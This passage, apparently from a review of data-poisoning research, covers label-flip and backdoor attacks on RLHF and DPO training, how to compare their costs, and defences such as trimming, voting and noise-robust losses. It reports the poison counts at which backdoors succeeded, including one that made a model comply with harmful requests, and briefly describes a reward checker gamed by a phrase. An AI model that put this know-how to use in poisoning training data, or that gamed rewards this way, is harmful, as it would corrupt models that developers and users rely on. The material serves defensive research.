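A developer can still use the lower limit. If making some harmful reward the best fit to the data takes at least 150 flips, an untrusted annotator who labels 100 comparisons can't do it. Like the certificates for DPO, this rules out only one exact target, and training that stops before reaching an optimum could still end near that target.

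### Tests on language models

Kusaka and colleagues also tested PCM on whole language models trained with DPO, where its assumption of fixed features doesn't hold. They first used RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels to make the models give longer answers, then used PCM to search for a smaller set of changes. They trained three versions of each model from the same starting point, one on the clean labels, one on RankPoison's and one on PCM's. Training took three passes through the data in batches of eight, with τ at 0.1.

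They measured the effect by comparing each answer's length with that of the clean model's answer to the same prompt and averaging the relative increases. An increase of 0.44 means that answers were 44% longer on average. The table gives these increases with their standard errors.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Length increase, RankPoison | Length increase, with PCM |
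|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.01 |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 1.08 ± 0.36 | 0.87 ± 0.05 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 1.63 ± 0.55 | 1.27 ± 0.15 |

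The reduction in flips rises with the number of comparisons per feature in all six cases, which is consistent with the fixed-feature theory. The largest reduction is for Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, where the flip rate falls from 5% (8,040 labels) to about 3.5% (roughly 5,600). The earlier rough calculation for random flips would give a reduction of about half here, but RankPoison's flips are harder to replace.

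PCM saved nothing on a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, which has 3,820 comparisons. The researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing, leaving about 3,056 for training, but even the smallest of the three models has 3,072 features. With fewer comparisons than features, the comparisons can't determine every weight, and there may be no alternative to the original attack for PCM to find. Kusaka and colleagues say they checked the uniqueness condition for all their language models, but the condition as they describe it can hold only on the two larger datasets.

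PCM did not reliably preserve the effect on length. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the increase in length fell by half, from 0.55 to 0.27, which is proportionally more than the number of flips fell. For Llama 2 13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the increase grew from 0.25 to 0.37. Both changes are many times their standard errors, but the paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, so the standard errors probably reflect differences between prompts. They don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the model on the same labels.

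For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, the errors are too large to show whether PCM weakened the attack. A few short answers can strongly affect the average relative increase. If nine answers stay at 200 tokens and the tenth grows from 5 tokens to 55, the average relative increase is 1.0, although the total length rises by less than 3%. The researchers left out a few HH-RLHF prompts to which the clean model gave an empty answer, because calculating the relative increase would have required dividing by zero.

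Yang and colleagues' analysis of DPO with neural policies suggests why the match is imperfect. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by τ times the difference between two vectors, one for each response, which describe how the response's log-probability depends on the model's parameters. These vectors have billions of entries, one per parameter, and they change during training. PCM matches only the 3,072 to 5,120 features of the initial model's last layer. Matching every parameter would usually leave the attacker with only the original labels, because there are at most 160,800 comparisons.

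Even where answer length stayed the same, as for Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the content of the answers may have changed. PCM doesn't apply RankPoison's quality filter when it chooses replacement flips, so the new flips could affect harmlessness more. Kusaka and colleagues report only length for their language models, but they show that the two attacks produced similar distributions of answer lengths, which is stronger evidence than similar averages. A more direct test would compare the probabilities that the two attacked models assign to the same responses.

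## Comparing the costs of different attacks fairly

In the language model tests by Kusaka and colleagues, PCM flipped fewer labels than RankPoison, and in five of the six settings it also lengthened answers by a different amount. If one attack flips fewer labels but also has a weaker effect, we can't tell which is better from the number of flips or the size of the effect alone.

Researchers can make a sound comparison in two ways. They can fix the effect and compare costs, for example by finding how many flips each attack needs to make answers 20% longer. Or they can fix the cost and compare effects. Either way, they have to run each attack at several budgets and plot its effect against its cost. Suppose two attacks lengthen answers by these amounts:

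| Labels flipped | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 20% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Attack B | 2% | 8% | 24% | 42% | 50% |

At a flip rate of 2%, A has more than twice the effect of B, but at 4% B has the larger effect. Making answers 20% longer takes a flip rate of 2% with A and about 2.75% with B, while making them 34% longer takes 4% with A and about 3.6% with B. A study that tested only one flip rate could therefore have found either attack stronger, depending on the rate it chose. If one attack's curve lies above the other's throughout, that attack has the larger effect at every flip rate and needs a lower flip rate to reach any given effect.

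Real attacks can behave like this. For example, choosing which comparisons to corrupt by DPO score hardly helped Pathmanathan and colleagues when they corrupted 0.1% of the data, but it made their attack much stronger at 0.5%.

### What has to stay the same

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that the results of poisoning attacks are highly sensitive to changes in the testing setup. Researchers had tested attacks with identical objectives under different conditions, so it was unclear which ones were more effective. The paper also found that existing methods may not work in realistic settings, and it proposed standardised benchmarks for later attacks.

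A fair comparison holds at least six things constant:

- The cost measure: both attacks need the same unit, norm and permitted range.
- The attacker's knowledge: RankPoison uses response lengths and the scores of a clean reward model. PCM also needs the feature vectors of the model that the developer will train, so part of its saving may come from knowing more.
- The data: PCM removed 8% to 13% of RankPoison's flips on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF.
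- The learner's training: Fu et al. ran one attack against Llama 2 7B under five preference learning methods. Average attack success ranged from 22.7 points under IPO, a variant of DPO, to 30.0 under DPO itself.
- Tuning effort: Fu et al. also tried eight triggers in an attack that makes Llama 3 8B mention Tesla. Success ranged from 5.1% to 96.6%. If researchers try eight versions of their own attack and one of a rival's, the comparison may mostly measure how hard they searched.
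- Random seeds: training involves chance, so each attack needs several runs, ideally with the same seeds as its rival.

Chance can make an attack seem to need less corruption than it does. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success at each of five budgets, and a researcher runs it once at each. There is a 67% chance that at least one run succeeds. If the researcher then reports the lowest successful budget as the cost, the attack would fail at that budget in about four out of five repeats. A better definition of the cost is the lowest budget at which the attack succeeds in a stated share of runs, such as nine in ten.

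The same limits on side effects should also apply to every attack. Dropping these limits can make an attack look stronger, as it did when RankPoison ran without its quality filter.

### Random flips, proven limits and computing effort

Flipping labels at random shows how much an attack achieves without choosing its labels carefully. Researchers need to say which labels they drew the random flips from, because some random baselines, such as RankPoison's, already favour the attacker's goal. Kusaka and colleagues report results for random flips only on artificial data, not in their language model tests.

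A proven lower limit shows how much room is left to improve an attack. Suppose random flips reach a target after 2,000 changes, a chosen attack needs 400, and a proof rules out anything below 100. The chosen attack needs 80% fewer changes than random flips, and no future method can reduce its 400 changes by more than three quarters. In the tests on artificial data, PCM's total change before rounding was at most about four times the lower limit, so no attack that produces the same reward could need less than about a quarter of that total.

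A limit on cost can be fairly compared with an attack's cost only if both are for the same goal. For example, Yang and colleagues derive limits that each apply to one set of target weights, so they don't limit the cost of making the learner give longer answers in general.

Researchers should report how much computing an attack needs separately from how much data it corrupts. In one test, the lattice and greedy methods of Yang and colleagues flipped the same seven labels, but the lattice method took about 5,000 times as long. Combining the two measures into one score would require deciding how many seconds of computing count as much as one flipped label. No single answer would suit both an attacker who has many computers but access to few labels and one who has few computers but access to many labels. Computing also gets cheaper, so an attack that needs few flips but a lot of calculation could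 become practical even if the learner doesn't change.

The relevant computation is what the attacker uses to choose labels, including any used to train models for that purpose. Researchers who test an attack also train the victim model, but in a real attack the developer does that training.

### Effect per flip

Dividing an attack's effect by the amount of data it corrupts is a quick way to compare attacks, but it can mislead. For PCM and RankPoison, the next table shows the average relative increase in answer length per percentage point of labels flipped. RankPoison always flipped 5%, and PCM flipped between about 3.5% and 4.6%. The last column divides the difference between the two ratios by its standard error, treating the two results as independent.

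| Dataset and model | RankPoison | With PCM | Change | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.088 | 0.092 | +5% | 1.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 0.058 | 0.065 | +12% | 1.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 0.050 | 0.081 | +61% | 10.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.110 | 0.078 | −29% | −4.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 0.216 | 0.248 | +15% | 0.4 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 0.326 | 0.318 | −3% | −0.1 |

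The effect per flip rises in four settings and falls in two, but only one rise and one fall are larger than two standard errors. For Llama 2 13B on HH-RLHF, RankPoison's length increase was 1.63 with a standard error of 0.55, so the 3% fall is almost no evidence of a real difference. Even the two clear differences might disappear if the models were retrained, because the standard errors probably don't include variation between training runs. However, both attacked models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could detect smaller differences than this calculation does.

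Using the ratio also assumes that an attack's effect is proportional to the number of labels flipped. In the made-up example, attack A lengthens answers by 10% per percentage point of labels flipped at a flip rate of 1%, but by only 7.6% per point at a flip rate of 5%, so flipping fewer labels makes it look more efficient. Attack B looks more efficient when more labels are flipped, with its ratio rising from 2 to more than 10. RankPoison's effect doesn't look proportional either, since the attack failed at a flip rate of 1% and weakened above 5%.

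If the effect is proportional to the number of flips, it must also be zero at zero flips, but this measure of length can be positive even then. Suppose two clean models each give answers of 100 or 200 tokens with equal probability, independently of each other. A change from 100 to 200 counts as +1, and a change from 200 to 100 counts as −0.5. The average relative increase is therefore 0.125, although neither model tends to give longer answers. The zero-flip point on a cost–effect curve should come from a second clean model, trained with a different seed, to show how large this background effect is.

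### The missing comparison

Kusaka and colleagues did not test RankPoison at PCM's lower flip rates, so their results don't show which attack has the larger effect for the same number of flipped labels. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, PCM flipped about 3.5% of the labels and made answers 27% longer on average. If RankPoison's effect were proportional to the number of labels it flips, it would make answers about 38% longer at that rate, and an attacker would do better to use RankPoison with fewer flips than to use PCM. But if RankPoison loses most of its effect near 3%, PCM could still lengthen answers more.

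On PKU-SafeRLHF, the missing runs would probably need many seeds. PCM flipped only slightly fewer labels than RankPoison there. If the length increase is proportional to the flip rate, cutting RankPoison to PCM's flip rates would lower its length increase by only 0.02 to 0.06, and differences between training runs could easily hide a change that small.

Another useful control would be to remove flips at random from RankPoison's set until it is the same size as PCM's. If this smaller set worked as well as PCM's, PCM's calculation would have added nothing in that setting. Researchers could also compare the attacks at 5% by using PCM to shrink a larger RankPoison attack to that rate.

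### A count or a share

Flipping 250 labels corrupts 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000 and 0.025% of a dataset of a million. Whether the count or the share is more informative depends on how the minimum number of flips changes as the dataset grows. When a dataset becomes ten times larger, the share falls to a tenth if the attacker still needs 250 flips, but stays the same if the attacker needs 2,500. In the earlier rough calculation for PCM and random flips, the same growth raises the count about threefold and cuts the share to about a third.

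Nika and colleagues prove that, for both RLHF and DPO, an attacker can produce the target policy by adding a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the existing dataset. The number can grow with the dataset because the existing comparisons all pull on the learned weights, and their total pull can grow with their number. In the paper's construction for RLHF, the attacker adds identical comparisons in which the preferred response scores t higher than the other under the target reward. Each one adds an opposing pull of t/(1 + e^t), which is never more than about 0.28. Doubling the existing data can therefore double the number of comparisons to add.

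Yang and colleagues describe this as the number an attacker needs, but the theorems show only that it is sufficient. Nika and colleagues prove a lower limit for DPO, but they subtract the size of the existing dataset from it. With λ = 1 and target weights 10 away from the reference weights, the limit is about 360 minus the number of existing comparisons, if we ignore the attacker's tolerance. The limit is therefore negative for datasets of more than about 360 comparisons, and rules out no attack on them.

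In some simple cases, however, the number of added votes has to grow in proportion to the number of honest ones. If two of eight annotators prefer y to z, an attacker who wants a majority for y has to add five votes. If 200 of 800 prefer y, the attacker has to add 401, because each new batch of honest votes favors z and has to be outvoted.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a very different pattern in pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of general text. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double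 that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 20 times smaller. The experiment tested only three counts, so the minimum number of documents needed could have risen from 110 to 240 as models grew without changing which attacks succeeded. But the backdoors also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents, which makes such a rise less likely.

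Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the data that most directly counteracted the attack did not grow with the dataset.

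The two papers are consistent because their attackers have different goals. Nika and colleagues require the whole policy to be close to a target, including on prompts where honest data favour different behaviour. A backdoor has to change behaviour only after a trigger that honest data almost never contain. In a reward model with fixed features, one feature could represent the trigger and be zero in every clean comparison. Adding clean comparisons would then not directly affect that feature's weight, and the number of poisoned comparisons needed would stay roughly constant. Souly and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

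The settings differ too. A poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, all under the attacker's control, and the model learns to predict its text, while an added comparison tells a learner which of two responses to favour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, and that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through later fine-tuning. An attack on a finished product may therefore need more poisoned documents than the number measured at the end of pretraining.

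Neither result shows how the minimum number of label flips grows with the size of the dataset. An attacker who can only flip labels can't add a trigger. To reverse the preference on one topic, such an attacker will tend to need more flips as the number of comparisons on that topic grows, whatever the size of the rest of the dataset. The safest practice is to report the number of flips together with the size of the dataset, and to repeat the attack at several sizes.

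Whether a count or a share of corrupted labels is more useful also depends on what limits the attacker. If a malicious annotator labels 500 comparisons, a developer can compare that number directly with the minimum number of corrupted labels an attack needs. An attacker who controls one of ten annotation companies can corrupt more labels as the dataset grows, so a share is easier to interpret.

### Testing many models at a fixed cost

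*PoisonBench* compares effects at equal cost across 21 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Fu et al. trained each model with DPO on clean and on poisoned data, using two kinds of triggered attack:

- Content injection makes a model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. The attacker poisons 3% of HH-RLHF by rewriting the preferred responses to include the chosen subject.
- Alignment deterioration makes a model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The attacker poisons 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on each of these qualities, by swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

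For content injection, attack success is how often the poisoned model mentions the subject when the trigger is present, minus how often the clean model mentions it. For alignment deterioration, attack success is the drop in a score from a separate reward model. A second measure shows whether the poisoned model behaves like the clean one when the trigger is absent.

Average success at content injection ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. The goal mattered just as much, since the poisoned Llama 2 7B mentioned Tesla 4 percentage points more often than the clean model did, but Trump 96 points more often. Alignment deterioration varied less, with averages from 13 to 31 points, and it affected helpfulness and instruction-following more than truthfulness and honesty. These figures don't show which kind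 of attack is more efficient, because the two used different datasets, poisoned shares and measures of success.

Fu et al. also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% for three models. They report that the logarithm of the frequency f with which a model mentions the subject rises in a straight line with the share r. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, the fitted equation is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41.

With natural logarithms, the equation gives mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.25% when 1% of the data is poisoned, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The effect per poisoned example is therefore far from constant. By this equation, a small amount of poisoned data does very little, although Fu et al. conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour.

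Solving the equation for the poisoned share shows how much data an attacker would have to poison in each model to get the same effect. By this estimate, making half of all answers mention Tesla would take about 4.7% of the data for Llama 3 8B and 6.9% for Phi-2. The second figure lies outside the tested range, and the fitted curves are unreliable even inside it. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the equation predicts that 140% of answers will mention Tesla when 5% of the data is poisoned. The real curve has to level off before 100%, so the share needed for a large effect has to be measured by training models on data poisoned at those levels.

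## Defences that raise the minimum cost

The minimum amounts of corruption given so far apply when the developer trains on the recorded data unchanged. A defence changes the training method or the data, and so changes how much corruption an attack needs. Some defences guarantee that even a corrupted learner earns at least a known reward or stays within a known distance of the clean policy. Others prove that no attack with K or fewer changes can alter a decision, much as the certificates for DPO do for a single target policy. Developers can also look for suspect labels and correct, down-weight or remove them, but this increases the corruption needed only if they flag the labels an attacker would choose.

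### Working backwards from the cheapest attack

An attacker who makes the smallest possible change to the rewards leaves a recognisable pattern. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker solves the problem set out by Rakhsha and colleagues, with the change to the rewards measured by Euclidean distance. This attacker lowers a rival policy's score only until it is exactly the margin ε below the target policy's score.

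Suppose one state has three actions with true rewards of 0.2 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. The attacker wants the learner always to choose A, with a margin of 0.1. The smallest attack raises A's reward to 0.65 and lowers B's to 0.55. It leaves C's reward unchanged because it is already more than 0.1 below A's.

A learner given the margin can infer from B trailing by exactly 0.1 that the true rewards are 0.65 − α for A and 0.55 + α for B, where α is unknown but at least zero. If it always chooses A, its true reward could be very low. If it chooses A and B half the time each, α cancels out and it earns 0.60 whatever the attacker did, which is the best worst case of any policy. An undefended learner would earn 0.2, and the best policy earns 1.

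In larger environments, the learner solves a linear program that maximises its score under the altered rewards. For each rival that trails by exactly ε, the program requires that a larger α for that rival not lower the learner's true score. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the altered rewards, so the developer can calculate a guaranteed minimum for the true score without knowing the true rewards.

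The defence also limits how far the policy falls short of the best one. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the defence removes roughly half of the attack's damage in the worst case. In the example, the shortfall drops from 0.8 to 0.4, which is exactly the limit. If actions strongly affect the next state, the defence can do worse than the target policy under some true rewards, although the guaranteed minimum still holds.

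When ε is unknown, the learner can use an assumed upper limit. The defence does nothing if that limit is too low. A limit that is too high does no harm if an attack happened, but it may make the learner give up the best policy when the data is clean. For example, if the true rewards had been 0.65 and 0.55 all along, mixing A and B would have reduced the learner's reward by 0.05.

The limit also determines the minimum size of a successful attack. In the example, the attack with a margin of 0.1 has a Euclidean size of 0.64. If the learner guards against margins up to 0.5, an attacker of this kind needs a larger margin, which requires a change of more than 0.92.

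All this depends on the attacker making the smallest change. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence no longer detected every rival that the attacker had pushed down, though it still performed better than no defence in both test environments. Looking for rivals within 0.1 of the margin instead of 0.0001 made the defence more resistant to noise, but could lower its score without noise. The method also requires a table of states and actions and accurate knowledge of where each action leads.

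### Certifying a policy by vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes only a limit on how many trajectories (recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards) the attacker changes, whatever the attacker's goal. It splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and has these subpolicies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part by its contents alone, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one subpolicy.

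Suppose 50 subpolicies control a car, and in some state 31 vote to brake, 12 to steer left and 7 to steer right. Corrupting one subpolicy can move one vote from braking to steering left, which reduces the lead of 19 by 2. Braking still wins by 22 votes to 21 after nine such changes, but loses after ten. The action is therefore certified against nine changes. In general, an action is certified against K changes if its lead is more than 2K.

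Altering a reward in a trajectory counts as two changes, because the altered trajectory may land in a different part. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers four altered trajectories, but it holds even if the attacker rewrites everything in those four, including states and actions.

Even when all 50 subpolicies agree, the certificate can't cover more than about 25 changes, or 0.25% of a dataset of 10,000 trajectories. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit, and generally raised the certified number in the experiments, but it leaves each subpolicy with less data to learn from.

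The vote is often closest in the states that matter most, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore also try adding up votes over several recent steps. Suppose ten subpolicies favour an action by 6 to 4 now, but favoured it by 9 to 1 at each of the previous three steps. Corrupting one subpolicy could tie the current vote. Over all four steps, the vote is 33 to 7. Corrupting one subpolicy reduces that lead of 26 by at most 8, so the action survives three corruptions.

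Adding up votes over several steps works only if the right action rarely changes between steps. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, it raised the number of training-data changes the defence was certified to withstand, but voting at each step separately was often better in Breakout and in a highway-driving task.

COPA can also certify a minimum total reward for a whole episode. Assuming the environment is deterministic, an algorithm follows every sequence of actions that K changes could produce and takes the lowest total reward. When votes are added up over time, finding the exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, so the algorithm uses a set that may include impossible actions. The certified minimum is still valid but may be lower than necessary.

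### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang and colleagues' defence for preference labels uses the same fixed gradient shifts as their attack. The length of a comparison's shift, called its impact, does not depend on which response the label favours, so a developer can rank comparisons by impact even after an attack.

Hard trimming removes the K comparisons with the highest impact, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft trimming keeps them but gives the comparison ranked j a weight of e^(−(K+1−j)/c), where a larger c reduces the weight less. In the five-comparison example with K = 1, both methods act on the fourth comparison. The table shows the learned weight, with c = 1 for soft trimming.

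| Method | Clean labels | Fourth label flipped | First label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.21 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Hard trimming | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Soft trimming | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Under ordinary DPO, flipping one label reverses the learned preference. Both defences raise the minimum to two flips, but hard trimming also discards the uncorrupted fourth comparison. The remaining labels then have more influence, and flipping the first one leaves the learner with no preference.

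Yang and colleagues prove that, after hard trimming, no attack with K flips can move the average gradient further from its clean value than

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest impacts and δ is the next highest impact. The first term bounds the error that trimming causes, and the second bounds the effect of flips that trimming doesn't remove. As before, dividing by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the error in the weights.

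This formula can't show that trimming reduces the worst case, because its limit for trimming is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO, under which K flips can move the average gradient by at most S/N. In the example, the limits are 0.6 for ordinary DPO and 1.05 for hard trimming. The paper also gives a tighter limit that uses the actual error from trimming, but calculating that error requires the clean labels.

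A third option, which works with or without trimming, is to penalise moving away from the reference policy, as described earlier. This makes the weights less sensitive to flipped labels, but it pulls the learned policy away from the clean DPO policy even when nobody has attacked the data.

### One defence against several attacks

Yang and colleagues tested these methods by flipping 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They chose the flips at random, by highest impact, or with the greedy attack on 160,000 comparisons described earlier. They also tested other researchers' methods, including rDPO, which corrects for random flips; Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits badly; and WDPO, which is meant for cases where the people who supply preferences differ from the people who use the model.

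The table gives the KL divergence between the clean DPO policy and each trained policy, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower values are better.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest impact | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
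| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Hard trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Hard trimming does best against the attack on the highest-impact comparisons, because it removes exactly the labels that the attacker flipped. It does worse than no defence against the greedy attack, because the 48,000 comparisons it removed included many honest ones and only 42% of the attack's flips.

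Most of the improvement against the greedy attack comes from the penalty. Trimming reduces the divergence by only a further 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. WDPO has the lowest divergence, but it is nearly as large without any attack.

The zeros in the first column apply only when the developer knows there was no attack and sets K to 0. If K stays at 48,000 on clean data, the divergence is 0.018 for hard trimming and 0.007 for soft trimming. In further tests on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each, every method with a penalty did worse than ordinary DPO when the greedy attack flipped 5% of the labels, and better when it flipped 20% or 30%. A developer who expects a small attack may therefore lose more from these defences than from the attack.

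Choosing K is difficult too. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out data, but a real developer would have no clean policy to compare with. For hard trimming without a penalty, the K they picked was nearly always zero. The greedy attack was also not designed to get around the defences, and one that was might do more damage.

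### Losses built for noisy labels

The results for rDPO show how a correction for random noise can make a chosen attack worse. If ε is now the assumed flip rate, rDPO replaces each comparison's loss with

((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε).

When flips are random, the correction recovers the true vote share on average. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer a polite answer and 30% of votes flip at random. About 58 votes then favour politeness, and the correction gives (0.58 − 0.3)/0.4 = 70%. If an attacker instead flips 30 of the 70 polite votes, 40 remain, and the correction turns 40% into 25%. The correction multiplies any departure from an even split by 2.5, whether honest annotators or an attacker caused it.

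Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each comparison from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the model, and how strongly the model prefers one response. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference, the loss is

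−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

A comparison with ε = 0.5 has no effect on training, and one with a higher ε pushes the model towards the opposite label. FA-DPO therefore also identifies suspect labels. The table shows how often the trained models ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Dataset and model | Flip rate | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
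| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

FA-DPO loses almost nothing at a flip rate of 40%, but the test favoured it. Xu and colleagues scored each comparison with a formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every comparison that scored above a threshold. Flips that follow a regular pattern like this are easier to recognise than flips chosen for their effect on a target policy.

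Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels alone can't show whether annotators preferred politeness, or preferred rudeness and had their labels flipped. To distinguish the two, FA-DPO has to rely on what the model learns early in training. If an attacker has flipped most of the labels on some topic, the model may learn the false preference first and then treat the honest labels as errors.

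*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's own judgement. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses a limited number of the comparisons in each small batch that most contradict the model. It also reduces the influence of the comparisons with the largest losses. This is meant to stop a few unreliable comparisons from dominating an update.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF without flipping any of them. According to one automated judge, 20.6% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded after ordinary DPO and 1.6% after CompassDPO. They report that CompassDPO's advantage is especially clear when they flip some labels.

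Dr.DPO did nearly as well on the same unaltered data, at 2.0%. Yet in tests by Yang and colleagues, the greedy attack moved Dr.DPO more than three times as far from the clean policy as it moved ordinary DPO. They argue that once a model starts to fit the attacker's labels, the uncorrupted comparisons have high losses, so Dr.DPO gives them less weight. CompassDPO uses a similar signal, so it might have the same weakness.

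### Random flips are a weak test

Ordinary DPO, which has no defence, diverged by 0.041 after 48,000 random flips but by 0.289 after the same number of chosen flips. As in the earlier example of polite and rude answers, random flips weaken the majority's preference without reversing it. Some have no effect, because 22% of the comparisons in the DPO experiment (35,256) were between responses with identical features.

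The number of flips can be even more misleading when the attacker cares about only one topic. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern that topic, and 70% of their labels favour a polite answer. Polite answers would still have a majority after 30,000 random flips across the dataset, but an attacker could remove that majority by flipping 201 of the topic's polite labels, or 0.2% of the dataset.

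The same distinction applies to verifiable rewards, which a program calculates, for instance by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. Suppose the checker randomly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A policy that is right with probability p then earns 0.1 + 0.7p on average. More accurate policies still earn more, so the errors slow learning without changing which policy is best.

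Suppose instead that the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. If 1% of the model's answers contain it at the start of training, the checker's measured error rate is at most 1%. But a policy that always uses the phrase earns the full reward of 1 without solving anything, and training will tend to make the phrase more common. The error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't show whether a checker is good enough.

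### Repeated annotation and audits

Asking several people to judge each comparison may be a simple way to make labels harder to flip. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of a large pool of annotators, and the developer assigns annotators at random. The attacker decides 10% of the labels if one annotator judges each comparison, but holds at least two votes in only 2.8% of comparisons if three annotators judge each one and the majority wins.

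However, one corrupt vote is enough to decide the label when the two honest annotators disagree. If honest annotators choose the more popular response 80% of the time, they split in 32% of cases, and the attacker's total rises to 10.6%. Tripling the cost of annotation then gives no protection against this attacker, although it still reduces honest mistakes. If honest annotators choose the popular response 95% of the time, the total is 5.1%, about half of what it was with one annotator. Repeated annotation therefore protects clear comparisons much better than close ones.

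Audits also struggle to distinguish a small attack from ordinary disagreement. A developer could ask trusted annotators to judge a random sample of comparisons again and look for unusual disagreement. If honest annotators choose the popular response 80% of the time, the second judgement would differ from the first in 32% of cases without any attack. Flipping 0.3% of the labels raises this to only 32.1%. Detecting such a small rise reliably would take roughly 750,000 comparisons, far more than most preference datasets contain.

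Trusted annotators are more useful when they check the comparisons with the highest impact. In the five-comparison example, trimming the fourth comparison raised the minimum number of flips needed to reverse the learned preference from one to two. Checking its label instead, and correcting it if necessary, raises the minimum to three, because the honest label stays in the data and counteracts the other flips. Checking also leaves the weight learned from clean labels at 1.21.

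In the larger experiment by Yang and colleagues, perfectly rechecking the 48,000 highest-impact comparisons, or 30% of the dataset, would have corrected 42% of the greedy attack's flips. The corrected flips accounted for 59% of the attack's total impact, but nearly 28,000 flips would have remained.
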